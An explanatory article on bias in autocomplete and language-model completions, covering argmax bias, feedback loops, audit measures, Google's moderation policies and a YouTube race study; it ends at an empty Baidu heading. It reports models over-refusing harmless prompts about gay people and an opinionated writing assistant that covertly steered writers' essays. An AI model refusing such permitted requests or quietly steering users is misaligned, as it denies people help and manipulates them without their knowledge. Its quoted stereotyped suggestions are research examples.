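# Bias in autocomplete and suggested text: stereotypes, political slant and effects on users

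## How autocomplete works and what counts as bias in it

Autocomplete is any feature that suggests how to finish what a person has begun to type. Search engines show search suggestions, a list of completed queries under the search box. Email programs and word processors usually show an inline suggestion, a few words at the cursor that the writer can accept with a key. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can add whole sentences to any opening text, and the added text is called a completion.

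People use autocomplete to type less and avoid misspellings, but its suggestions have also led to lawsuits. In 2010 a French appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque" (roughly, "scam") next to the name of a distance-learning centre. Google argued that users had searched for those words and an algorithm had merely counted them. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, recounts that the court held the company responsible anyway. The strength of Google's defence depends partly on how autocomplete generates its suggestions.

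### How a search engine picks its suggestions

A search engine draws its suggestions from a log of past queries. In the typical design, which *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes, a program looks up popular queries that start with the letters typed so far. The simplest way to rank these candidates is by how often people submitted each one. *Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries* (2023) points out that this approach assumes people will keep searching for what they searched for before. That assumption fails for anything seasonal or newly in the news, so some systems rank by a forecast of each query's popularity instead.

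Many systems now work in two stages. *Synthetic Prefixes to Mitigate Bias in Real-Time Neural Query Autocomplete* (Rajan, Verma and Liu, 2025) describes the one at Walmart. The shop's search box first retrieves the 50 most popular queries that match the typed letters, allowing for one wrong character. A small neural network then reorders them using signals such as the time of year, the shopper's device and the department of the previous search. A query too rare to make the first 50 never reaches the second stage, however well it would suit the shopper.

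Google publishes less about its method. According to its help page, predictions start with common past queries and also depend on the language of the query, the searcher's location, trending interest and the user's own past searches. In a 2020 article, Google gave the example of "driving test", which brings up different place names in California and Ontario and different spellings of "centre". Even signed-out users see searches similar to their recent ones unless they turn that setting off.

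The company then moderates the suggestions by blocking or removing some of them. Google's automated filters block suggestions that they classify as violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, and those unlikely to lead to reliable pages. Staff remove what the filters miss, along with close variants. Separate rules forbid suggestions that attach disparaging terms to a named person or that amount to a position for or against a politician or party. Users can still get results for a blocked suggestion by typing the whole query.

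When a suggestion is missing, either few people searched for it or the company removed it, and nobody outside the company can tell which from the search box. For *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, published in 2026, Jhaver interviewed 20 regular users. They broadly agreed that search companies should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, but they wanted to see more of how the removals work and where each suggestion comes from.

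### How a language model continues a sentence

A language model composes suggestions rather than choosing them from a list of finished queries. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, selects one, adds it to the sentence and repeats. The probabilities come initially from the training text, and this influence can be traced in at least one model, OLMo, because its makers released everything they trained it on. In *How Far Can Bias Go*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched that collection for sentences that mention any of 220 occupations together with words for women or men. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. The model's completions correlated with this pattern and slightly exaggerated it.

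Developers rarely release a model in that raw state. They train it further on examples of instructions and good answers, and on judgements about which of two answers is better. For OLMo, this training made women less under-represented overall, though Thaler and colleagues found that the model still linked particular jobs to particular genders.

The last influence is the system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the user's text and that the user normally does not see. It can change completions without retraining. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) built a writing tool and instructed its model to take a side on whether social media is good for society. The tool's inline suggestions appeared after the writer paused for about two seconds and, apart from their content, looked like those of any other writing assistant.

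Search suggestions are also getting harder to distinguish from the output of language models. In May 2026 Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a new search box with AI-powered suggestions "that go beyond autocomplete". It will probably be harder to argue that such a box's suggestions only reflect what people have searched for.

### From a small difference to a uniform suggestion

Suppose that in a language model's training text, "the engineer said" is followed by "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40% of the time. A model that has estimated this correctly gives "he" a probability of 0.6. If the program picks its suggestion at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 60 users in 100 see "he". If it always shows the most likely word, all 100 see "he", and they would even if the share in the training text were only 51%. The training text and the probabilities are the same under both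 methods, so the difference comes only from the rule for choosing what to display.

Statisticians call this argmax bias, after the mathematical notation for choosing the option with the highest value. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, measured it in American voter files, where a commercial vendor estimates each voter's race and keeps only the most likely category. In North Carolina, the share of voters labeled African-American was 28.2% smaller than the share who described themselves that way. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the gap, and keeping only the most likely category accounted for the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues also proved that the effect occurs even when the probabilities are accurate, unless the model can predict every case with certainty. The same arithmetic applies to autocomplete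 when it shows only one suggestion. The broader term is bias amplification, which Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use when a model makes certain predictions for some groups more often than its training data would suggest.

A list of suggestions can include the minority answer, but this helps only to a limited extent because users favour the top suggestion. Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014), in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, analysed about 1.6 million queries to Microsoft's search engine Bing and found that users chose the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. If "he" were listed first and "she" second, and users chose between them in that ratio, more than 71% of those choices would be "he".

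Search logs alone cannot show whether people pick the top suggestion because it is the best or because it is at the top. In 2014, Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues tested this in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion* by recording volunteers' eye movements during 14 search tasks. Some tasks showed suggestions in the search engine's own order, and others in random order. Participants chose the top suggestion in 16.3% of cases with the original order and 16.9% with the shuffled one. They also looked at it for nearly as long, 524 milliseconds against 555. The study covered only 331 queries, and its tasks were neutral, such as finding the height of Machu Picchu. Still, the result is hard to explain except by position.

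### The feedback loop

A search engine logs the suggestions people choose and uses that log to rank later suggestions. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) defines a feedback loop as a process in which past rankings make the data seem closer to users' preferences than it is, and the next model is trained on that data.

In a hypothetical case, 600 people type the same few letters. Of these, 294 want query A and 306 want query B, but A is listed first. If one person in six takes the top suggestion whatever it is, roughly the rate in the eye-tracking experiment, then 51 of those who wanted B submit A, and the log records 345 searches for A and 255 for B. A now has 57.5% of the searches although most people wanted B, so it stays first. Its lead grows no further as long as everyone else's preferences stay the same.

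A shocking suggestion also attracts new interest. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google because searches for her name brought up suggestions about escorts and prostitution. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) describes how the press coverage led even more people to search for these phrases and click on them.

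The number of searches prompted by a suggestion is hard to measure. Hiemstra cites one estimate, by the data analyst Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, for the question "are Jews evil", which Google removed from its suggestions in 2016. People asked such questions about 10% less often in the year after the removal than in the year before. The comparison has no control group, and interest may have been falling anyway. Even if the removal caused the whole drop, about nine in ten of these searches did not depend on the suggestion.

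Engineers have tried to weaken the loop by changing the data. Rajan and colleagues took complete queries from sessions in which shoppers had not used autocomplete, shortened them to plausible beginnings ("black leather jacket" becomes "black l") and mixed these with the ordinary click data. The "bias" in their title refers to the advantage of already being on top, not to bias about social groups. Hiemstra replaced the query log with the clickable text of links on web pages. In a test on old AOL searches, his method predicted the full query better than the log did once the user had typed two words, but worse after only a few letters. A weakness of this method is that people can manipulate links too.

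### Stereotypes, group differences and slant

People use the word "bias" for at least three findings about autocomplete. One is the stereotype, a generalisation that ties a trait to a whole social group. A single suggestion can contain one, such as "why are Asian parents so strict". A screenshot proves that the suggestion appeared, but not how often or to whom.

Suggestions can differ systematically between groups even when each one is harmless. For example, suggestions about a politician's spouse may follow women's names far more often than men's. Finding such a pattern takes a lot of data. Haak and Schaer argue that search companies and users catch most openly offensive suggestions, but that skewed distributions of topics go unnoticed because a search box offers at most ten suggestions. To collect more, they add each letter of the alphabet in turn to a politician's name, which yields up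 to 270 suggestions at the first step.

Slant is a systematic tendency to favour one side of a contested issue. It need not involve a social group. A writing assistant that offers everyone arguments against social media has a slant, even if each argument is reasonable.

Judging whether any of this is bias requires a standard of comparison, and researchers choose different ones. One is equal treatment, which means the output should stay the same when only the name of the group changes. Another is actual frequency, such as what people search for or how many women work in a job. For political slant, researchers can also compare the output with public opinion.

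The choice of standard can determine whether a text counts as biased. Thaler and colleagues measured how far the training text departs from an even split between women and men, on a scale where 0 is even and 0.5 is all one gender. Construction jobs scored 0.37, a split of about 87 to 13, and healthcare support scored 0.01. By the standard of equal treatment, the text is almost free of bias about healthcare support workers. But women do most caregiving work in the United States, so by the standard of labour statistics the same even split underrepresents them. Counting only "he" and "she" also ignores other pronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 language models on 40 occupations and also counted "they", which the models underused for jobs associated with either gender.

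Google defends differences in suggestions between similar topics by saying they reflect how often people search for different things. For example, people ask different questions about New York and San Francisco, so the suggestions differ. This defense has some merit, but Google also stresses that autocomplete does not simply show the most common queries. Trends, location and moderation also shape the suggestions, so they are weak evidence of what the public searches for.

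Public opinion is no easier to use as a standard. If 70% of a country supports a law and a language model writes for and against it equally often, the model treats the two sides equally but overrepresents the minority view. The result also depends on which country and year the opinion data come from. No standard is right for every purpose. Checking whether a tool exaggerates patterns in the labour market requires labour statistics, while equality is the right standard if the concern is that two job applicants will be treated differently.

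### How an audit works

An audit gives a system matched inputs and compares the outputs. The researcher writes an opening such as "why are [group]", changes only the group each time, and collects the results. The 2013 study of Google's suggestions and a 2024 test of seven chat models both used this method.

Comparing groups is difficult because everything else has to stay the same. Location, date and search history can all change a search engine's suggestions, so an apparent difference between two groups may come from running the searches on different days. Most language models choose each word partly at random, so their output varies even when the prompt doesn't. Thaler and colleagues therefore generated 50 completions for every combination of occupation, sentence beginning and setting, more than 3 million in total. They then discarded any completion that mentioned both genders or neither.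 This made counting simple, but it also means that a model that wrote mostly neutral sentences would be scored on only the few that mentioned one gender.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each suggestion. Haak and Schaer (2026), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, weight suggestions by their position in the list, because users pay little attention to the lower ones. The second suggestion gets 63% of the weight of the first, and the tenth gets just under 30%.

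### Four automatic measures

Researchers can't read millions of completions, so they use other programs for most of the scoring. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024), which tested seven chat models, used four measures that recur throughout this field.

Sentiment is how positive a text is. "They should look at themselves with pride" scores high and "they ruin everything" scores low. But a stereotype can be a compliment. One completion in the test, "Why are Asian people so good at math?", is positive in tone but still ascribes a talent to a whole group. It is just as easy to mistake concern for bias. Another completion was about what Jews should do to survive growing anti-Semitism, and a program that looks only at tone would tend to mark it as negative.

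Toxicity is how abusive a text is. A slur about older women is toxic, while a sentence about women becoming chief executives is not. Leidinger and Rogers chose a scoring program whose training examples included hatred without swear words, which helps it detect less obvious abuse. Yet most readers would not call "Why are Asian mothers strict?" abusive, so a system can score well on toxicity while repeatedly producing stereotypes like this one.

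Regard is how much respect a text shows a group, as distinct from sentiment, which is the general mood of the sentence. "The man was delighted to have got away with the theft" has high sentiment because it is cheerful, but low regard because it shows him in a bad light. Like sentiment, regard can be high when a text repeats a flattering stereotype. Leidinger and Rogers averaged the scores for positive regard, so a neutral completion lowers the average much as a disrespectful one does, and a low average may only mean that the model wrote something bland.

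The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a language model declines to complete, typically with a phrase like "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide a response". Refusals are hard to count. Leidinger and Rogers looked for them with both a list of typical opening phrases and a program that classifies answers by meaning, and the two methods agreed on only 76.93% of responses. For Falcon, they found no refusals with the phrase list but a rate of about 29% with the classifier. Some answers give a stereotype and then apologize.

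Refusals also distort the other three scores, because Leidinger and Rogers excluded them when calculating sentiment, toxicity and regard. For example, a model might receive 100 prompts about each of two groups. It answers all 100 about the first group, and 10 of those answers are offensive. It refuses 80 about the second group, and 4 of the remaining 20 answers are offensive. The offensive share of answers is twice as high for the second group (20% against 10%), even though users would see fewer than half as many offensive completions about it.

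Refusing to complete a sentence keeps a model from writing an insult, but refusals can also be biased. In the test, the word "gay" triggered refusals in several models, while "bisexual" rarely did. A system that refuses to complete any sentence about gay people, including harmless ones, treats the group as unmentionable, and an audit that counts every refusal as a success will miss this bias.

### Portrayal, service and influence on users

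Thaler and colleagues distinguish representation bias, which concerns how a group is portrayed, from allocation bias, which concerns what its members receive. Most audits of autocomplete look at portrayal. An inline tool would show allocation bias if, for example, it saved some writers less typing than others because it was trained on little text in their variety of English. Refusals can do both kinds of harm at once. If a tool refuses to help a gay teenager finish a sentence about being gay, the teenager goes without help and is given the message that the subject is improper.

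Auditing outputs cannot show whether suggestions change the people who see them. To study this, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions with the opinionated assistant. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after allowing for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control and did not notice any influence.

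That is evidence about what people wrote. To find out whether their opinions changed, researchers have to randomly assign people to different suggestions, or to none, and then ask for their views outside the writing tool. Otherwise they cannot rule out that a writer accepted a sentence to save time without agreeing with it.

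## Google's suggested questions about social groups, 2013 to today

Later audits of search suggestions about social groups took much of their method from *Why do white people have thin lips?* (Baker and Potts, 2013), a study by two linguists at Lancaster University in England. The journal accepted it in June 2012, so the search suggestions in it date from that year or earlier.

### How Baker and Potts collected and sorted the questions

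The linguists Baker and Potts typed a question word and the name of a group into Google, for example "why do black", "do gay people" or "should jews", and recorded the questions Google suggested. For "why do gay", Google suggested "men have high voices", "men get aids", "men lisp", "people exist" and "talk funny". Baker reports in *In the press* that they collected 2,690 questions about 12 groups. They then sorted the questions by the quality each one attributed to the group.

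Google's suggested questions about Muslims and Jewish people often concerned their appearance or behaviour, while those about white people often concerned their sexual attitudes. According to Baker, the groups with the most negative stereotypes were black people, gay people and men. He and Potts worried that suggestions stereotyped minorities and historically oppressed groups most, which fits the results for black people and gay people but not for men.

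Baker and Potts also collected questions about plain "people", and this category had the highest proportion of negative questions, according to the publisher's press release, Cision's *Don't be Evil?*. Those questions tended to be about why people do hurtful things. By this measure, Google's suggestions were less negative about gay people than about people in general. But "why do people lie" is a complaint about human nature, while "why do gay men lisp" assumes that one group shares a trait and asks for an explanation. The share of negative questions is therefore a poor measure of stereotyping unless researchers also examine what the questions assume.

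### What the study did not claim

Newspapers reported on the study in May 2013, and one asked in its headline whether Google was making people racist. Potts objected in *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’*, a blog post from CASS, the authors' research centre. She pointed out that the headline reversed the argument. Suggestions come from what people have already typed, so users may have made Google racist.

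She and Baker suggested that young or uncritical users might absorb stereotypes from the search box, and that others might repeat them elsewhere without recognising them as stereotypes. People who already held such views might feel that a respectable search page had confirmed them. She and Baker did not test any readers, and they did not claim that people who see a stereotype in a search box come to believe it. Testing these hypotheses would take a separate study of how people react, including what they find when they click.

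In an informal test, the linguist Nic Subtirelu, then a doctoral student at Georgia State University, followed the links that came up for a suggested question about black people's lips. CASS reports that he found some white supremacist pseudo-science, but that the first results mostly tried to answer the question with evolutionary biology. Academics might not have found these pages credible, but many of the pages acknowledged that the question overgeneralised. Subtirelu proposed that critics of racism write pages that match such questions, so that people who ask them find the stereotype challenged. This was only one person's search, but it shows that an insulting suggestion can lead to a page that disputes it. Press coverage had treated the harm from suggestions and the harm from the pages they lead to as one.

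Baker and Potts proposed that Google let users flag suggestions as offensive, and that it hide or remove a suggestion once complaints reached a certain level, much as YouTube let viewers vote down comments. Potts argued that if users had supplied the suggestions, the same users could moderate them. But a complaint threshold favours large and well-organised groups over small ones, regardless of the suggestion's content.

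### Google's defence that suggestions reflect searches

In May 2013, at the time of the newspaper coverage, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that some of Google's suggestions could be libellous. Like the earlier French case about a distance-learning centre, the German case concerned harm to a particular party's reputation. Potts stressed that her study was about harm to entire social groups, which libel suits are poorly suited to address. *The ethical dimensions of Google Autocomplete* argues more broadly that the debate has focused so much on lawsuits that other moral questions have been overlooked.

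Kayser-Bril (2020) reviewed a series of lawsuits over Google's suggestions in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated systems. In every case, Google argued that its suggestions came automatically from user behaviour and that it had no control over them. Most of the judges ruled against Google, replying that it removed pornographic suggestions whenever it liked. In 2012, after a campaign by anti-racist organisations, Google agreed to stop adding "is a jew" to people's names.

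The judges had a point, since Google itself has decided that some popular searches should not become suggestions. According to Miller and Record's *Responsible epistemic technologies*, Google's stated policy by 2014 was not to complete queries related to pornography, violence, hate speech or copyright infringement. In 2013 Google also removed the suggestion "die" after "autistic people should".

The defence also depends on the log of past searches being a fair sample of what the public wants to know. The philosophers Miller and Record describe a defamation case in Israel in which the plaintiff's lawyers got Google to suggest "takes chocolate milk" after the judge's name. They told the court that they could as easily have made it "takes bribe", and the plaintiff won. A small group can determine the suggestions for a rare search term, although one person's queries make almost no difference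 for a common one.

Even an accurate record of searches shows what people wonder about, which may differ a good deal from how things are. Miller and Record cite an analysis of American searches by the data analyst Seth Stephens-Davidowitz. Parents searched "Is my son gifted?" 2.5 times as often as "Is my daughter gifted?", and "Is my daughter overweight?" twice as often as "Is my son overweight?" Yet American girls were 11% more likely than boys to be in a programme for gifted children, and boys were 9% more likely to be overweight. Suggestions that reproduced these searches faithfully would reflect parents' preoccupations and misrepresent their children. Neither question is hateful, so a moderator who judges suggestions one at a time would have no reason to remove either.

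In 2013, UN Women, the United Nations agency for women, ran an advertising campaign that showed women's faces with real Google suggestions printed over their mouths, such as "have rights" after "women shouldn't" and "be disciplined" after "women need to". The agency presented the suggestions as evidence of how widespread discrimination against women was, a stronger claim than screenshots can support.

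### The 2016 reports and the written policy

In late 2016 *The Guardian* reported that Google suggested "evil" to people who typed "are jews". Complaints about other subjects soon followed, and the Daily Dot covered those about "did the Holocaust happen" and about questions beginning "why are girls so" or "why do black people". For the Holocaust question, it found no sites denying the Holocaust on the first page of results, so in that case too the suggestion was worse than the results. Other reports alleged a political slant.

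Until then, Google had described such suggestions as a reflection of what was happening on the web. Alina Leidinger, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the Tech Policy Press podcast that Google followed this defence with "emergency take-downs" of particular suggestions (Hendrix and Rand, 2023, *Choosing Our Words Carefully*).

More general measures came over the next two years. In February 2017 Google was testing a link under the search box for reporting offensive suggestions, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Method To Report Autocomplete Suggestions* (2017). Baker and Potts had asked for something similar, but no number of complaints triggers a removal in Google's system, and the company makes every decision itself. Google still tells users that it looks at each report but may not remove the suggestion.

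In 2018 Google widened its definition of a hateful suggestion, drawing on reports it had received. Inverse reported at the time that the earlier rule had covered only a fixed list of characteristics, including race, ethnic origin and religion. Leidinger and Rogers summarise the 2018 policy as covering derogatory suggestions about race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation, gender identity and any other characteristic associated with systemic discrimination.

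By July 2026 the policy had become a list of prohibited categories, including hateful content. Google also forbids suggestions that accuse individuals or groups of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established evidence. The rule against disparaging terms protects only named individuals, so the written policy is stricter about a suggestion that calls a named woman controlling than about one that calls women in general controlling, even though the filters screen for both.

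The policy also allows exceptions for suggestions with an educational, historical, scientific, artistic or documentary context, and for those that help people understand current events. Someone therefore has to judge whether a question about why a regime persecuted Jews, for example, qualifies as historical or counts as hateful, and Google does not publish those judgements.

Google's account of where suggestions come from has changed too. It still says that they reflect real searches, but adds that autocomplete may predict individual words and phrases using patterns found across the web, so a suggestion may not be a query that anyone has typed. Google also says that suggestions are not assertions of fact or opinion, though people might take them that way. It denied control over suggestions in court but no longer does so.

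These rules cover suggestions, but in August 2026 people complained about the answers that Google's AI writes above its search results. The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra, who co-wrote the Bing click study, saw a post about an Islamophobic answer to the query "am alone with a muslim" and reproduced it. His *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (Mitra, 2026) reports that the same words with "christian" or "hindu" did not seem to produce similar harm. Other users did report harmful answers about other religions, and Mitra thought that location, time or random sampling could explain the difference. Days later, Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) covered users' accusations that Gemini, Google's chatbot, was biased. Apparently, a search engine can remove harmful suggestions about a group and still show a worse answer about the same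 group on the results page.

### Testing what the engines remove

Outsiders can check Google's moderation only by typing queries and seeing what comes back. Kayser-Bril did this in 2020 with 33 openings, such as "the French are", in three languages. The openings concerned seven individuals and five groups. He sent them repeatedly to the four search engines with more than 1% of the European market. To keep location and search history from affecting the suggestions, he used a clean browser and Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from. He made 1,117 queries and received 5,365 suggestions, of which 1,789 were distinct.

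On average, almost one of the roughly five suggestions per query was slanderous or demeaning. Yahoo did worst by a wide margin. Bing looked fairly clean at first, but it responded so slowly that some suggestions never appeared. Among the 762 queries for which an engine returned anything, Bing gave more slanderous suggestions than Google. Only Google seemed to block suggestions for some groups that face discrimination. Kayser-Bril concluded that suggestions were as inappropriate as ever, but he had no earlier measurement to compare with, and he mixed individuals with groups. Microsoft, which owns Bing, thanked AlgorithmWatch and acted on suggestions that broke its rules. Google, Yandex and Yahoo's owner did not reply.

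A year later Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, collected suggestions from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo to study language models. After removing neutral statements, they had about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups. They too found that Google had switched off suggestions for groups that people often target, and that most of the offensive stereotypes came from Yahoo. None of the three engines gave a stereotypical suggestion about LGBTQ+ people. Gay people had been among the groups with the most negative questions in Baker and Potts's collection, so the change since 2012 was large for at least this group.

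In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023), Leidinger and her colleague Richard Rogers compared how the same three engines moderate their suggestions. They took their groups from earlier research, including the list by Choenni and colleagues, dropped colloquial names and rearranged the rest to match the groups that Google's policy protects. The resulting eight categories were age, gender, nationality, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, politics and lifestyle. For each group, they typed "why are [group] so" and examined the content and sentiment of the suggestions.

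Leidinger and Rogers found heavy moderation for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnicity, and much less for age and gender. Suggestions in the less moderated categories included negative sentiment and derogatory stereotypes. Google and DuckDuckGo moderated a great deal, while Yahoo moderated little. The table gives examples from their talk summarising the audit, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2023), and from Leidinger's interview.

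| Typed opening | Suggestions | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| why are Jews so | cheap, rich | Yahoo |
| why are women so | sensitive, controlling | Google or DuckDuckGo |
| why are men so | shallow, self-absorbed | Google or DuckDuckGo |
| why are Americans so | friendly | Google |
| why are Germans so | tall, smart | Google |
| why are Italians so | none | Google |

The lack of suggestions for Italians is unlikely to mean that nobody searches for "why are Italians so...", and Leidinger took it as a sign of moderation. Yahoo's suggestions make this interpretation more plausible because they show that people do search for stereotypes about groups for which the stricter engines offer no suggestions. The comparison is imperfect because the engines have different users and search logs.

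Leidinger called the pattern a "hierarchy of concern" and had trouble explaining it. Google seemed to treat many Western nationalities as sensitive, although few people would call Italians or the British marginalised, while it let through negative stereotypes about women. Hendrix and Rand report that she objected because Google's strictness did not match differences in power between groups and Google did not explain what it was based on. She did not think that moderating nationalities was necessarily wrong.

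The suggestions "friendly", "tall" and "smart" also show that flattering stereotypes remain when a filter removes only insults. The opening words of the audit's questions make such answers likely, because an adjective nearly always follows "so". Baker and Potts used a wider range of questions and a different set of groups, so comparing the two studies cannot show by what percentage Google improved.

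The gap for age is odd, because Google's 2018 policy covers age. Roy and Ayalon (2020), in *Age and Gender Stereotypes Reflected in Google's Autocomplete Function*, had already found stereotypes of older people in Google's suggestions. They argued that such suggestions could spread through "incidental learning", in which people absorb information without intending to or noticing it. For example, a carer looking for advice about old people reads the suggestions while typing a question. This mechanism is plausible, but collecting suggestions doesn't test it.

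### Should Google remove suggestions about groups?

Miller and Record argue in detail that it should. They reason that people's responsibility for the spread of false beliefs depends partly on what they can do about it. Searchers can do very little as a group, because they have only typed the same words and have no way to meet, make decisions or even know their combined effect. An individual searcher may also have done nothing wrong. Miller and Record give the example of "why are the Ferengi greedy?", a question about a fictional species from *Star Trek*. A person can type it without believing that the Ferengi are greedy, perhaps to find out who holds that belief.

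Miller and Record conclude that Google, which runs the system and can change it, should remove suggestions that result from organised manipulation, perpetuate damaging stereotypes, or attach negative characteristics to particular people. They add that users do not choose to see suggestions. People can avoid a racist website, but they will see the suggestions if they look at the screen while typing. They may also remember a claim after forgetting where they read it, and then believe it more than they did at first.

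The Ferengi example can also support the case against removing suggestions. If a prejudiced person and a critic of prejudice type the same question, removing it inconveniences both. Filters that cover a whole category also remove harmless questions. A student who types "why are Sikhs so" may want to know why Sikhs are so prominent in some profession, but an engine that suggests nothing for religious groups won't help. The loss for any one person is small, because typing the full question still brings up results. But over many searches, people see ordinary questions suggested about Germans and none about the groups that the company considers too sensitive.

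Removal has another drawback, which Miller and Record acknowledge. Suggestions show people what others wonder about, including opinions they would not hear in polite company or mainstream media. Without autocomplete, they write, a person might not know that others wondered whether Barack Obama was a Muslim. UN Women's campaign and Baker and Potts's study both depended on seeing such suggestions. If Google had already removed the sexist ones, the campaign would have had nothing to show, and the people who made those searches would have held the same views. Stephens-Davidowitz estimates that removal also does little to stop the searches.

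This objection is strongest for researchers and campaigners, who go looking for the suggestions, and weaker for a Jewish teenager who sees "evil" suggested while looking up something else. Journalists and researchers who want to know what people search for also have a better source in Google Trends, which measures the popularity of searches and which Google recommends over autocomplete for that purpose. There is therefore good reason to remove plain insults, but the case for switching off all suggestions about a group is much weaker. Doing so also removes harmless questions and, as the blanks for Italians suggest, does not reliably protect the groups that most need it.

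The harder disagreement is about who should decide what Google suggests. Google writes the rules, applies them and judges the complaints, and outsiders learn of its choices only through tests like those above. Commercial interests can also affect these choices. Miller and Record mention that in 2011 critics accused the company of giving in to the entertainment industry when it stopped suggesting file-sharing sites.

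### What users say about who should decide

The 20 people Jhaver interviewed for his 2026 study mostly held search companies responsible for moderating suggestions. They expected more moderation from a search engine than from social media, including moderation of hate speech and misinformation. They would remove several kinds of suggestions beyond illegal content, including fake news and stereotypes about identity groups, and they justified this by appealing to truth and decency.

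They were less sure about borderline cases. They saw moderation as a compromise between good information and access to different viewpoints, but struggled to imagine how a company could achieve it. They recognised that the political and technical problems were hard, and saw roles for lawmakers, website owners and users. Their trust in search moderation was falling but was still higher than their trust in social media platforms.

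Participants valued the flagging that Baker and Potts had proposed, but all agreed that the tools are hard to find. On an Android phone, a user must touch and hold a suggestion before the option to report it appears. Participants also wanted to know what happened to their reports and the reason for each decision. A study of 20 people cannot show how common these opinions are in the population, but it does show why a report button alone may not satisfy users, since someone who hears nothing back cannot tell whether anyone read the report.

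Many participants also asked for personal controls, such as blocking, muting or filtering out particular words. These would let people turn off suggestions about a certain group without deciding what everyone else sees. They would not address the harm that worried Baker and Potts, which was what other people read about that group.

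## Suggestions about race on YouTube and about social groups on Baidu

Most audits of search suggestions have tested web search engines with mainly Western users. Audits of YouTube and Baidu help show how far the patterns found on Google extend. YouTube belongs to Google and follows its autocomplete policies, but its users are looking for videos. Baidu, China's leading search engine, operates in Chinese and under Chinese law.

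### Five contexts for race on YouTube

For *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024) collected the suggestions YouTube gave in the United States for searches about white, black, Asian or Hispanic people. They combined 12 terms for each group, such as "black person" and "black women", with seven patterns built on the verbs "is", "does", "can" and "should". This gave 84 openings per group, for example "should a black man" or "white men can". A script typed each opening into a new private browser window without logging in. In July and August 2023 they ran the script three times through connections in five states. Location made little difference, as the results in the other four states were 87% to 97% consistent with those in New Jersey.

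The merged collection held 534 suggestions. Ha and colleagues removed duplicates and the many suggestions that had nothing to do with race, since "black" and "white" are also colours, which left 241. Before sorting these, they looked at about ten of the videos each suggestion led to, because some suggestions make little sense without them. "When an asian is kidnapped", for instance, leads to comedy sketches by an Asian YouTuber. They then grouped similar suggestions, without a fixed list of categories, and asked what each one implied about power between racial groups, an approach known as critical discourse analysis. Of the 241 suggestions, 217 fitted into five contexts.

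| Context | Example | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | can a black person become fair | 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability | white men can't jump | 34 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Culture | can a white person wear a kimono | 53 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| Social equity | is there a hispanic disney princess | 10 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Manner | run like a black man is chasing you | 0 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
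| All | | 98 | 87 | 28 | 4 |

Suggestions about white and black people were similar in number but covered different subjects. Almost a third of those about black people concerned their appearance or their manner, meaning aggression and inappropriate behaviour, compared with only one of the 98 about white people. Most suggestions about white people concerned talents such as rapping and dancing, or taking up the clothes, hairstyles and customs of other cultures. Of the 28 suggestions about Asian people, 17 were ethnic humour.

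Some of these classifications are debatable. Ha and colleagues put "how often should a black man wash his hair" under personal hygiene and linked it to an old stereotype about cleanliness, partly because no other group had such questions. They acknowledged that the suggestion might equally come from black people looking for advice about textured hair.

Ha and colleagues also found suggestions that resisted racism. "Can't keep a black man down" is a line from a 2Pac song about police brutality. "Every black man should have a latte" leads to a black comedian's joke that holding one makes a man look safe to the police. Often, though, the resistance is only in the video, so people who do not click on the suggestion miss it. For example, "Black woman can't buy a dress" reads like a jibe about poverty, but the top video shows bridal shop staff treating a black customer worse than a white one.

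A close reading like this can show that a suggestion appeared and what it means to people who know the meme or film behind it. It is much weaker evidence of how often suggestions appear. Because duplicates were removed, a suggestion that appeared once in one state counts as much as one that appeared everywhere in all three rounds. The openings also count equally, though people surely type some of them far more often than others. The table therefore does not show that 15% of the suggestions users see about black people concern their manner.

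Missing suggestions are even harder to interpret. For Hispanic people, 77 of the 84 openings brought up nothing relevant, compared with 67 for Asian people, 49 for black people and 48 for white people. Ha and colleagues took this as under-representation, but noted that people may search for "Latino" or "Mexican" instead. They also found that "do whites" brought up "do white lives matter", the slogan of a racist counter-movement, while no opening brought up anything similar for Black Lives Matter, an absence they described as a removal. However, all their openings joined the name of a group to a verb, and someone looking for the movement would more likely type "black lives". According to YouTube's *Find videos faster*, a suggestion may be missing because the search is unpopular or too new, because users reported it or because it breaks the rules.

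### Baidu and Google compared

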